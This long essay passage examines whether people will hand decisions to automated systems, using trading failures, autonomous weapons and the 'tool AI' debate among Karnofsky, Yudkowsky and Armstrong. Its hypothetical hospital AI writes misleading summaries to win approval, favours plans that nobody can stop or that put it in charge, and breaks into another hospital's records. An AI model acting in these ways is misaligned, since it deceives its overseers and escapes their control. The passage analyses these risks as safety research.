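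The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost over $460 million, more than the $440 million Sotala cited.

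Knight's staff were fully on the loop and had 45 minutes to stop the system, but they had no clear instruction about when to disconnect it. The SEC also noted that one of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies, so the firm could have protected SMARS in a similar way.

Knight is therefore weaker evidence for Sotala's claim than it first appears. SMARS followed fixed rules, and Knight's managers never decided to let it risk billions. They had set a $2 million limit but had not connected it to anything that would enforce it. The firm's history shows carelessness more than a calculated gamble. In October 2011, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, and it fixed that error without reviewing its controls more broadly. An AI-risk writer could find this more worrying than a calculated gamble, because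 a firm that never notices how much power its software has cannot weigh the risk.

### What the regulators changed

After the flash crash, Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms", brief standard halts that would allow time to restore order in a market. The SEC introduced circuit breakers, automatic pauses triggered by a sharp price move, for every stock in the S&P 500. In 2012 it approved a more refined system, limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around a stock's recent price. Rob Daly, a trade journalist, wrote in *The Telltale Trade* that beyond the circuit breakers and a proposed audit trail of all orders, regulators could do little to prevent future crashes.

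The SEC also adopted a market access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that are plainly erroneous or would exceed a preset financial limit for the customer or the firm. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule already applied to Knight when its software failed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

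None of these measures requires a person to approve a trade. The regulators accepted that people could not check orders at this speed and required other software to check them. People decide in advance how far a price may move or how much a firm may lose, and machines enforce the limit. The SEC criticized Knight for relying on human monitoring where it needed an automatic control.

The new rules did not end sudden collapses. In March 2012 BATS, an electronic exchange, began trading its own shares at $15.25, and they crashed almost immediately. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) studied collapses that resembled the crash of 6 May 2010 but were much smaller. It found evidence that market regulation itself produced them, which suggests that rules for fast markets can create new faults.

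### Is trading a good precedent for AI?

Trading shows that firms will let software commit very large sums without anyone approving each decision, and that they can keep doing so after a public disaster. Automated trading continued after both failures, and in 2013 the SEC still described it as increasingly important, crediting it with faster execution and some lower costs. The failures also hurt people who had not chosen the risk. Many of the worst trades on 6 May 2010 came from ordinary investors' orders, and some other traders got worse prices because of Knight's errors.

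These events are much weaker evidence that people would hand over broad authority. Trading software can place, change and cancel orders within limits that its owners choose, but it does not run the firm, and it has no plans that a pause would disrupt. When the Chicago exchange's Stop Logic mechanism paused the market for five seconds, no program tried to get around the halt. That does not show whether a highly capable AI would accept a pause or resist it.

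Sotala and Yampolskiy's forecast combines two advantages, speed and broad knowledge, that do not always go together. In the fastest trading, a large general model would be a handicap because it takes much longer than a simple program to produce an answer. Broad knowledge is more valuable in long-term investing, where people have time to review a decision. The forecast is most plausible between these extremes, for instance when a firm wants to read an unexpected announcement and trade on it within a second or two.

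Regulators have begun to treat AI as something that could add to a familiar danger. In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed AI's effect on markets and called "the forces of amplification" the committee's enemy. The committee can fight these forces in advance, by having institutions hold more capital, or after they appear, as the Bank did when it intervened in markets in autumn 2022. Both methods limit the damage from bad decisions without putting a person in charge of each decision.

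This works in finance largely because financial mistakes are unusually easy to contain. An exchange can stop everyone at once, a five-second pause in trading does almost no harm, and officials can cancel the worst trades after the close. Knight could not reverse its losses, but they were financial, and the firm merged with a competitor the following year while the market kept operating. Few other fields have a central authority that can pause all the participants and undo what they did. Armed forces have no such authority over them, which is why some writers fear a military version of the flash crash.

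## Why would armed forces take people out of firing decisions?

Armed forces have at least as strong a reason as trading firms to hand fast decisions to machines, because a fighter pilot who reacts too slowly may die, not just lose money as a trader would. Military writers made this argument years before Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed it in their survey.

Military planners often describe combat as a repeated cycle, called the OODA loop, in which each side observes the situation, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster can act again before its opponent has responded to its last move. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, a Dakota Digital Academy article, draws on four war games about future combat that its author attended. Participants often argued that unmanned, networked systems could complete the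 cycle faster than an enemy. The argument convinced the author, though the article still calls for human control.

### If the faster side wins

Suppose two opposing missile crews can each destroy the other. A crew needs 12 seconds to fire: two for its sensors to find the enemy launcher, one for software to identify it, eight for an officer to check and approve the shot, and one for the missile to launch. Doubling the speed of every machine would save two seconds, while removing the officer would save eight. If only one crew removes its officer, it fires after four seconds, when the other crew's officer has had one second to check the shot.

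The general argument is that if the faster side wins, each side must shorten the time it takes to decide and fire. Machines get faster with each generation but people do not, so people account for a growing share of that time. Eventually, removing them is the only way left to save much of it, and once one side does so, the other has to follow.

The conclusion holds only where seconds decide the outcome. An air force that plans to bomb a bridge tomorrow gains nothing by saving eight seconds on approval. The machine must also choose targets well enough, since a crew that fires first at a decoy wastes a missile and reveals its position. But it may not need to choose as well as a person. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

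Thomas Adams, a retired lieutenant colonel of US Army special operations, made an early version of the argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), published in the US Army War College's quarterly. He argued that new weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and would make the battlefield too complex as well. Speed is only part of the problem. If 500 drones attack a base at once, a commander with 20 operators cannot have someone approve every shot, even if each drone is slow. The quarterly republished the article in 2011, so its editors presumably thought its argument still held.

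By 2012, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen had noted that the US military eventually wanted the operators of robot weapons to be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". An operator in the loop must approve a shot before the weapon fires. With the operator on the loop, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it, so a distracted or undecided operator allows a shot that they would otherwise have prevented.

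Sotala listed this plan in 2016 as an example of voluntary release under competitive pressure. The example fits because the planners wanted the change for their own reasons, without a machine tricking them. But they were considering whether a weapon could fire without a separate order, which is a much narrower power than running a military campaign.

### Seconds to accept or override

Missile defence was the best existing example. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organization, and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing against "killer robots". It described "automatic weapons defense systems", which detect an incoming missile or rocket and respond automatically to neutralize it. Human Rights Watch (2013) gives the examples of the Phalanx gun on American warships, a related American system that defends against rockets, artillery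 and mortars, and Israel's Iron Dome.

With some of these systems, the operator can only accept or override the computer's plan, and must do so within seconds, before the enemy's missile arrives. A missile that first appears on radar 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and in about 17 seconds at 900 metres a second. The defenders need part of that time to track the missile and destroy it at a safe distance, so the operator has even less time to decide. Sotala added that this may be too little for a meaningful decision.

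Missile defence shows that armed forces will almost eliminate human approval when they would otherwise lose a ship, but it is weaker evidence that they will go further. Sotala and Yampolskiy conceded that these systems are better described as automatic than autonomous, because they carry out pre-programmed steps in a structured environment. An incoming missile is also unusually easy to identify, since very little else flies at a warship that fast. Even so, they mention automatic defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people.

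### Jamming, reaction time and cost

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, gave a fuller account of the incentives. He opposes autonomous weapons but argued that critics needed to understand why armed forces would want them. He described three pressures, only one of which concerns speed.

**Communications.** A remotely piloted aircraft such as the American Reaper sends huge amounts of data to its operators by satellite and radio, so bandwidth limits how many an air force can fly at once. Only countries with satellites, or with allies who share theirs, can fly them over long distances. An enemy can jam the signals or attack the satellites, which would probably be among the first targets in a war between major powers. Submarines must stay silent before and during combat to avoid detection, so a remotely operated one could hardly fight at all.

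This pressure would exist even if there were plenty of time to decide. An unmanned submarine might follow a ship for hours, but if it cannot contact its base, nobody can approve the attack. The owner then has to choose between a weapon that can attack without approval and one that cannot attack. Sometimes a different kind of link can keep a person in control. Russian and Ukrainian forces, for example, fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect, though a cable is less useful for an aircraft that must cross an ocean.

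Sparrow illustrates the decision-speed argument with air combat, where victory may depend on combining information from several sources and deciding within seconds. He thought modern combat already pushed the limits of the human nervous system, and suggested that in future only autonomous systems might react fast enough to survive.

Flying a drone is extremely dull most of the time, and tired pilots make mistakes that cause accidents. Operators also need training, salaries and medical care. An autonomous aircraft might crash less often and eventually cost less to run.

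These savings resemble the ones that lead firms to automate, and American planners took them seriously. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a report by the US Air Force's chief scientist that identified reduced manpower as the greatest potential source of savings. They also note that in 2000 Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. But an unmanned aircraft can still have a pilot on the ground. The accidents that Sparrow hoped to prevent happen at launch, at recovery and on the way to the battlefield, and an autopilot could fly the aircraft through all of these stages while a person still decided whether to fire. Cost is therefore a good reason to automate flying, but it gives armed forces little reason to automate the decision to fire unless approving attacks is the operators' only remaining job.

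Unreliable communications may be the strongest of the three pressures, because helping people decide faster does not relieve it. Better displays can help an officer approve a shot in three seconds instead of eight, but that does not help if the signal never arrives.

### From missiles to people

*Losing Humanity* was mainly about weapons that might be developed after missile defence systems and would search for their own targets, including people. Its critics and supporters disagreed about whether going from missile defence to such weapons was a small step.

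Whether autonomous weapons already existed depended on how autonomy was defined. A pressure sensor determines when a landmine explodes, so under a loose definition autonomous weapons are old. A definition that requires free will puts them far in the future. Sparrow took a position between these, calling a weapon autonomous if it can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight, and if it is complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. He added the uncertainty condition partly to exclude systems like Phalanx.

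The best-known advocate of such weapons was Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who was also helping to develop them. He argued that they might eventually obey the laws of war better than actual soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities. A robot feels no fear or anger, and its designers can make it take more risk to itself while confirming a target.

His critics replied that he underestimated how hard it is to recognize a legitimate target. A robot would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, while moving and in poor light. Even perfect vision would not be enough, because in some places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and an old tank may be in a playground for children to climb on. A soldier trying to surrender is not a lawful target either. Progress in machine vision since 2016 has weakened the objection about umbrellas more than the one about surrender, because recognizing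 surrender requires understanding what people intend.

Sparrow accepted part of each side's case. He thought that confining autonomous weapons to narrow settings could make recognising targets much easier, but that using them against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He still favoured a ban because he thought such weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, although he admitted that this argument was weaker than some critics had claimed.

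Lawyers disagreed too. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2013) opened his reply to *Losing Humanity* with Seneca's remark that a sword is only a tool in the killer's hands. He argued that autonomous weapons were not unlawful in themselves and that the existing law of war could govern their use.

The decision-speed argument is stronger for defending against missiles than for attacking people. A ship's crew has seconds to respond to a missile but little doubt about what it is. Soldiers watching a man with a metal tube in a crowded street are much less sure what they are seeing, and they often have more time. So the case for taking people out of the decision tends to be weakest where a mistake is most likely. Combat between aircraft or submarines falls somewhere between these cases, with few civilians nearby and a strong need for speed or silence. Weapons that choose their own targets could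 plausibly spread there first.

### Could a war start like the flash crash?

Each side might control its own weapons well and still lose control of how the two sides' weapons interact. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, did the most to popularize this fear. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) examined the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. Two years later, Scharre compared the 2010 flash crash with a "flash war" in an article that his Washington think tank republished in part (CNAS 2018).

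Such a war might begin with two fleets patrolling the same strait. One fleet's software moves its drones closer whenever an unknown aircraft approaches. The other fleet's software classifies approaching drones as preparation for an attack and aims missiles at them. The first fleet's software classifies the aiming as hostile and fires. Each rule is defensible on its own, and each fleet may have tested its rules thoroughly in its own exercises, but neither could test them against the enemy's software, which is secret. If each response takes two seconds, five responses take ten, and an officer may still be reading the first alert when the shooting starts. EFF, a digital rights group, considered such interactions the greatest risk of military AI because they would be extremely complex and impossible to model.

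Big wars are harder to start this way than big market crashes. An order to sell travels at the speed of light, but ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move, which gives people time to call each other. The danger should be greatest where armed forces already face each other at close range, or where they fight with cyberattacks. A person can also be a safeguard when there is time. Defense One (2015) contrasted the flash crash with an incident in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a malfunction and did not alert his superiors. The magazine proposed keeping people in the loop as "human circuit breakers", but the operator of a ship's gun does not have the minutes Petrov had to think.

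The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggested automatic circuit breakers that would restrict what military AI may do when fighting exceeds a preset intensity. A stock exchange's circuit breaker stops all traders at once, but if only one navy's weapons paused, its enemy could keep firing. An enemy who learned the threshold could also trigger the pause on purpose. Two rivals could agree on a common threshold in peacetime, but each would have to trust the other's software without being able to inspect it.

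Removing autonomous weapons would not entirely remove the danger. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history of a flash war between the United States and China that ends in a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story is a warning rather than evidence, but it shows how leaders could still give the orders themselves without understanding how they had reached that point.

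Scharre did not expect all of warfare to speed up soon. In Big Think's *Hyperwar*, an extract from his writing, he argued that if huge swarms of AI-controlled drones proved successful, other armed forces might have to copy them to survive. But he thought this was "likely decades away, if at all", because small swarms are far from a whole battlefield run by AI.

### Why commanders might keep control

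Commanders have their own reasons to resist taking people out of firing decisions. An officer who sends out a weapon is responsible for what it hits, and an unpredictable weapon may hit friendly troops, reveal a planned attack or start a fight that the government wanted to avoid. Armies also can't buy insurance against starting a war, whereas firms can sometimes insure themselves against bad decisions by their software.

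Military doctrine also values judgment. *Warfighting*, the US Marine Corps' basic statement of doctrine, holds that "a military decision is not merely a mathematical computation". *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes this line but warns that the search for fast and accurate options may remove people from many procedures. In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Herr (2015) looked at past military operations and the technology of the time and concluded that reports of human obsolescence were exaggerated. Analysts had wrongly predicted it before, which is a good reason to doubt that people will disappear from war altogether, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will disappear from particular firing decisions, as they largely have in missile defence.

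The US Department of Defense set out its position in Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept that phrase.

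The directive requires tests and reviews, and senior officials must approve certain weapons before anyone develops or fields them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though people often think it does. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, from the Arms Control Association, points out that the directive leaves open what counts as "appropriate" judgment about the use of force. A captain who switches on her ship's gun for an hour because she expects a missile attack has exercised such judgment without approving any particular shot. A general who sends drones to hunt for tanks in a valley for a week might claim to have done the same. Anyone writing a ban would have to decide where to draw the line between these two cases.

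According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon's 2012 text applied lighter rules to weapons that fire under human supervision only if they were used for local defence against attacks that were urgent or came in overwhelming numbers, and did not select people as targets. The organization said this was close to its own view of defensive systems, so in 2012 the Pentagon and its critics roughly agreed on when the need for speed justified automatic fire.

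According to Hill and Gerras (2026), American politicians promised during the Cold War that a person, never a machine, would decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. The directive contains no such promise about the weapons it covers.

### Policy and practice in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a person initiates actions, and a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

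This official doctrine makes the decision-speed argument and describes the same shift that Wallach and Allen described in 2012, from human approval to human monitoring. They were right about the direction, but fourteen years later the doctrine still treated approval as current practice and monitoring as a future step. That is slower than one would expect if competition left armed forces no choice. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any.

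A presidential memorandum in June also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. In the autumn Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for the plan, Vincent (2026) reported in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new command would give autonomous weapons a budget and officers whose careers depend on them. Whether those weapons may fire without approval is a separate question, and it is hard to settle while the terms remain unclear. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement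 about what "autonomous weapons" means.

International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. States have held them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol based on those elements.

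The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a weaker result. The states agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument but left open whether it would be binding, News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. But the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and the convention works by consensus. Some delegations even objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

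The split only partly supports the idea that competition forces every state to delegate firing decisions. Two major military powers resisted binding limits, which fits that idea. But Ukraine, which was fighting a war with heavy drone use, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A state can want a limit that also binds its enemy and still build the weapons while no such limit exists.

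Battlefield use is harder to judge. Campaigners cite a growing number of reports that armed forces are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. However, News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks. From the ground, a drone that chose its own target can look the same as one with a remote pilot. The difference is in its software and records, which the army that launched it has little reason to publish.

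The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. On 25 June it had announced a network of AI agents to speed up battle management and targeting. Officials said these agents would continuously scan intelligence and give commanders options, while people made every targeting decision. This arrangement is close to the tool AI that Karnofsky recommended.

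## Could a powerful AI be kept as a tool that only advises?

Karnofsky wanted people to keep the final say over everything an AGI might recommend, as they do over targets under the Pentagon's 2026 plan. If developers can build an AGI that only advises, people can benefit from a powerful AI without letting it act on its own.

### A tool for cutting hospital deaths

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating, from the data they have, which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it in a form the user can understand, along with its likely effects and the other actions that scored well.

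Suppose 50,000 patients a year stay in a hospital and 1,000 of them die there. The manager asks a very capable AI how to reduce that number. An agent would start on whichever plan scored highest, but a tool would show her a list:

| Plan | Fewer deaths in the hospital each year | Other effects shown |
|---|---|---|
| Send dying patients home or to a hospice | 400 | They die elsewhere |
| Refuse the patients with the worst chances | 250 | More deaths at other hospitals |
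| Check every patient for sepsis each hour | 120 | High staff costs |
| Postpone routine scans and move the staff to emergency wards | 90 | Longer waits for scans |

The top two plans reduce the number of deaths counted without saving anyone. An agent would already be discharging patients, but because the tool only advises, the manager just has to notice that she asked the wrong question. She asks again, this time counting everyone who comes to the hospital for treatment and dies within 30 days, wherever they die. Checks for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, now rank first.

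The proposal's main attraction is that it lets people correct mistakes. Karnofsky believed that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent if people launched an all-powerful agent, even if a hundred leading experts had checked the case for its safety. With a tool, people could test a goal on the screen first, and the tool might eventually help them design a safe agent.

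Karnofsky also argued that people should picture AGI as a tool by default. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, gave its answers aloud, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. He thought practically all software could run this way, because programmers can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any.

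In their 2011 emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that an AI kept as a tool would be unsafe in the wrong hands. Karnofsky called it enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the software itself.

### What a planner has to understand

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the Singularity Institute. "Just make suggestions" is a simple instruction in English, but Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, listed four parts of the tool that nobody had explained how to build:

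- a grasp of what the user wants, such as patients who survive rather than patients who die elsewhere
- a model of the world that predicts what each plan would do
- a way to find good plans without examining all of them
- a way to explain a plan to the user

The program Karnofsky sketched in his emails to Tallinn looped through every possible action. If the hospital has 60 yes-or-no decisions, there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a million of them a second would need more than 36,000 years. A real tool would have to take shortcuts, so the plans on the manager's screen would depend on those shortcuts as well as on her question, and the best plan might not be among them.

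A tool's plan is hardest to explain when people can't understand it. Yudkowsky imagined a tool that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, though nobody can check that the protein will fold as predicted. In the hospital, the tool might recommend a different dose of a common drug for patients with a certain pattern across 300 blood measurements. If the manager asks why, the true answer may consist of several million numbers.

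She could tell the tool to offer only plans that people can understand. But then it has to predict how people will react to its explanations. Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was correct. In a less extreme version, a hospital's tool reports that a patient will die whatever the doctors do, so they withdraw treatment and he dies.

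Yudkowsky was right that a safe tool is much harder to build than it sounds. He mainly argued that building one would take the same kind of experts as building a safe agent. His argument does not show that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent, and he did not rule out a tool as the best approach.

People can also test a plan without understanding it. The hospital can give the new dose to 500 patients, keep 500 others on the old one and compare the results. This works for plans that people can try on a small scale and stop, but not for a plan to reorganize a country's whole health service at once.

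In the comments below the reply, Karnofsky pointed out that he couldn't follow Google Maps' raw calculations either, but its route display showed him what he needed to know. Yudkowsky answered that a route planner is far simpler than a mind. He mentioned that the winning entry in a contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations blended 107 algorithms and was much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good displays for understanding its choices, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

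Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without their owners' approval, and cars change the fuel mix without the driver's. Factory robots and trading programs also act without approval. These examples refute half of the claim. Most software could display its choices and wait for a person's answer, but much of it does not, because the answer isn't worth the trouble of getting it.

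### What the summary leaves out

Stuart Armstrong thought the AI's summary of its plan was nearly the whole problem. The best plan for a large goal will be a long series of small steps, such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician, and will rarely have an obvious label such as "kill the patients". Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that users would therefore depend on the AI's own account of where the steps lead.

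The hospital's plan to postpone scans would save 90 lives within 30 days. The screen correctly lists longer waits, but it omits the cancers that doctors would find too late because of the delay. Over the following ten years, those late diagnoses would cause more deaths than the plan prevents, all outside the 30-day measure. The sepsis checks are expensive, so the manager chooses to postpone the scans. The tool has not tricked her, because nobody instructed it to show the later cancer deaths.

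An AI that only advises can't list every effect of a plan, because a large change also affects details such as the laundry schedule and the queue for the car park. Yudkowsky gave a similar example in his exchange with Karnofsky. If one plan for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection, an AI that doesn't account for the value of music may leave out that loss.

Karnofsky wanted users to be able to ask the tool how a plan would affect anything they cared about. A cancer specialist at the meeting would probably ask about late diagnoses, so this is a real safeguard for familiar kinds of plan. It is much weaker for a plan unlike anything people have tried, because nobody knows which questions to ask. Armstrong added that people cannot find the best way to summarize plans by comparing summaries, because they do not know what the plans would actually do. Experts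 could study a few plans in full and check the summaries against them, but he thought this added little security.

The argument shows that human approval doesn't make a plan safe. But it gives no reason to prefer an agent, which would postpone the scans without giving anyone the chance to ask.

Armstrong also claimed that the tool would be driven to deceive its users. That depends on what the tool ranks. Suppose the hospital's board has a 50 percent chance of accepting the costly sepsis plan, a 90 percent chance of accepting the scan plan with the vague summary, and a 10 percent chance of accepting the scan plan if the summary mentions the cancers.

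- If the AI ranks plans by what would happen if people carried them out, the sepsis checks win, with 120 lives saved against 90. Hiding the cancers changes nothing.
- If it ranks messages by what would happen after people read them, the vague summary wins with 0.9 × 90 = 81 lives. The sepsis plan scores 0.5 × 120 = 60, and the honest summary of the scan plan scores only 0.1 × 90 = 9.

An AI that ranks messages this way is an agent whose only action is to put words on a screen. Karnofsky's tool ranks plans, and one of Armstrong's readers also objected that a tool only reports which plans would score highest.

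The line is easy to cross by accident, though. If the board keeps rejecting plans, the manager may ask the AI for plans the board will adopt. The AI then has to predict the board's reaction, and a misleading summary can raise a plan's score unless the designers keep the summary's wording out of that calculation. Armstrong also noticed that a plan people would abandon halfway achieves little, so plans that nobody will want to stop, or that nobody can stop once they have begun, will rank higher on the list.

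### Plans that put the AI in charge

Armstrong (2014) made a simpler argument in *Tools want to become agents*. The best plan makes good use of everything the AI's owner has, and the AI is one of the most useful of those things. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

The hospital's list might therefore begin with a new option, which is to let the software set drug doses and assign beds by itself, for 200 fewer deaths a year. A less obvious version could be a plan that introduces a treatment routine so complicated that nurses have to consult the software every few minutes and do whatever it recommends.

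One reader objected that a tool with a limited task should do that task and stop, just as Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains. He acknowledged that he had only a toy example and that the real question was how far it applied to actual systems.

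The argument is a good prediction of the advice people will get. If the software is better than the staff at adjusting doses, an accurate tool will report this, and the manager will have a recommendation to delegate from the source she trusts most. The argument does not show that a tool would free itself, because the manager can ignore the recommendation or exclude such plans from the search.

### Danger during the search

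Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the software's search for a plan could itself be dangerous, even before the user sees a result. A powerful search may find a solution its designers never intended. The software may also have to plan the search, deciding where to look, what information it needs and how to use its computers. If it does this well enough, it begins to behave like an agent.

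The hospital's tool might calculate that a neighbouring hospital's records would improve its estimates, and break into that hospital's computers to get them. Tallinn had given an extreme version in 2011, warning that a system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to answer a question.

As a remedy, Karnofsky's essay proposed that the tool treat its existing data as fixed, apart from perhaps a few safe ways of collecting more that its programmers had approved in advance. If other data would help, it should print a request for them. This is a good answer if programmers write the search themselves and know every action it can take, but a weaker one if the software has learned its own search methods, because then nobody has written separate code for each action it might take.

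### Who adds the agency?

People who say that tools blur into agents may mean either of two things. One is that the design already contains agency that its makers overlooked, as when the hospital's AI ranks messages by their effect on the board or breaks into another hospital during its search. The hospital wrongly believes it has a tool, and nobody has decided to give the AI autonomy, so this is closer to an escape than to voluntary release.

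In the other case, the tool works exactly as promised, but its user builds an agent around it. Only this case is voluntary delegation. Tallinn explained that a short "master" program would be enough: it queries the tool for the best next action, carries it out and repeats. He imagined someone using such a loop to find the best data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. The hospital could create an agent without changing the tool by running a program that queried it every minute for the best dose for each patient and sent the answers to the bedside pumps.

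Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the two, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person." Connecting them was not easy, but people were tempted to do it. Yudkowsky observed a year later that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in another Google Maps, and driverless taxis now carry passengers. When Tallinn asked whether adding the loop would be rather trivial, Karnofsky said it probably would.

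One of Karnofsky's best arguments also works against him. If the calculation is separate from the action, a programmer can easily replace "carry out the plan" with "display the plan", but a user can just as easily change it back.

Karnofsky's own proposal allowed people to delegate more to a tool, as long as each step followed a successful test. He wrote that they could give the tool more freedom to collect data by removing steps of human review once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he described a cycle in which people examine the AI's plan, adjust the program until the plan looks safe and carry out the plan by other means. He thought more automation might be appropriate after enough successful rounds.

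A reader of Armstrong's 2014 post asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". A hospital, for example, might let its advisory software adjust the dose of one painkiller after 10,000 recommendations that no doctor had needed to correct. This is reasonable by Karnofsky's standard. The next year, the hospital could let the software adjust a second drug, and then assign beds. But 10,000 ordinary cases provide little evidence about how the software would handle a rare emergency, or how the permissions would work in combination.

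### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He explained his reasons at length in an accompanying document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

Karnofsky had once thought that the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts seemed worried. But after Bostrom's book attracted wide attention, he did not see any AI researchers answer it with an argument like his. This is fairly weak evidence against the tool proposal. Karnofsky himself said that many researchers had not thought much about the subject, so their silence may have had nothing to do with the merits of his argument.

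His technical reasons were stronger. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Karnofsky came to think that this might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Such a program can learn which drug dose to give without listing the options and their consequences for a doctor to read. He also realized that both reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results. He did not abandon the tool idea, but he now saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

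### The "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since revived the idea with a different design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. One part generates theories to explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The other part takes a question, its context and a possible answer, and uses these theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true.

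The manager could enter "the hospital checks every patient for sepsis each hour" as the context and "fewer than 900 patients die within 30 days" as the possible answer. The AI might return 0.7. She would have to enter the plan to postpone scans as a separate query, and the AI would have no preference between the two results.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can be dangerous in the way agents are only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. Their design keeps the intelligence, leaves out the goals and restricts the AI's actions to returning probabilities. They address both goals and actions because agency is a matter of degree and one safeguard might fail.

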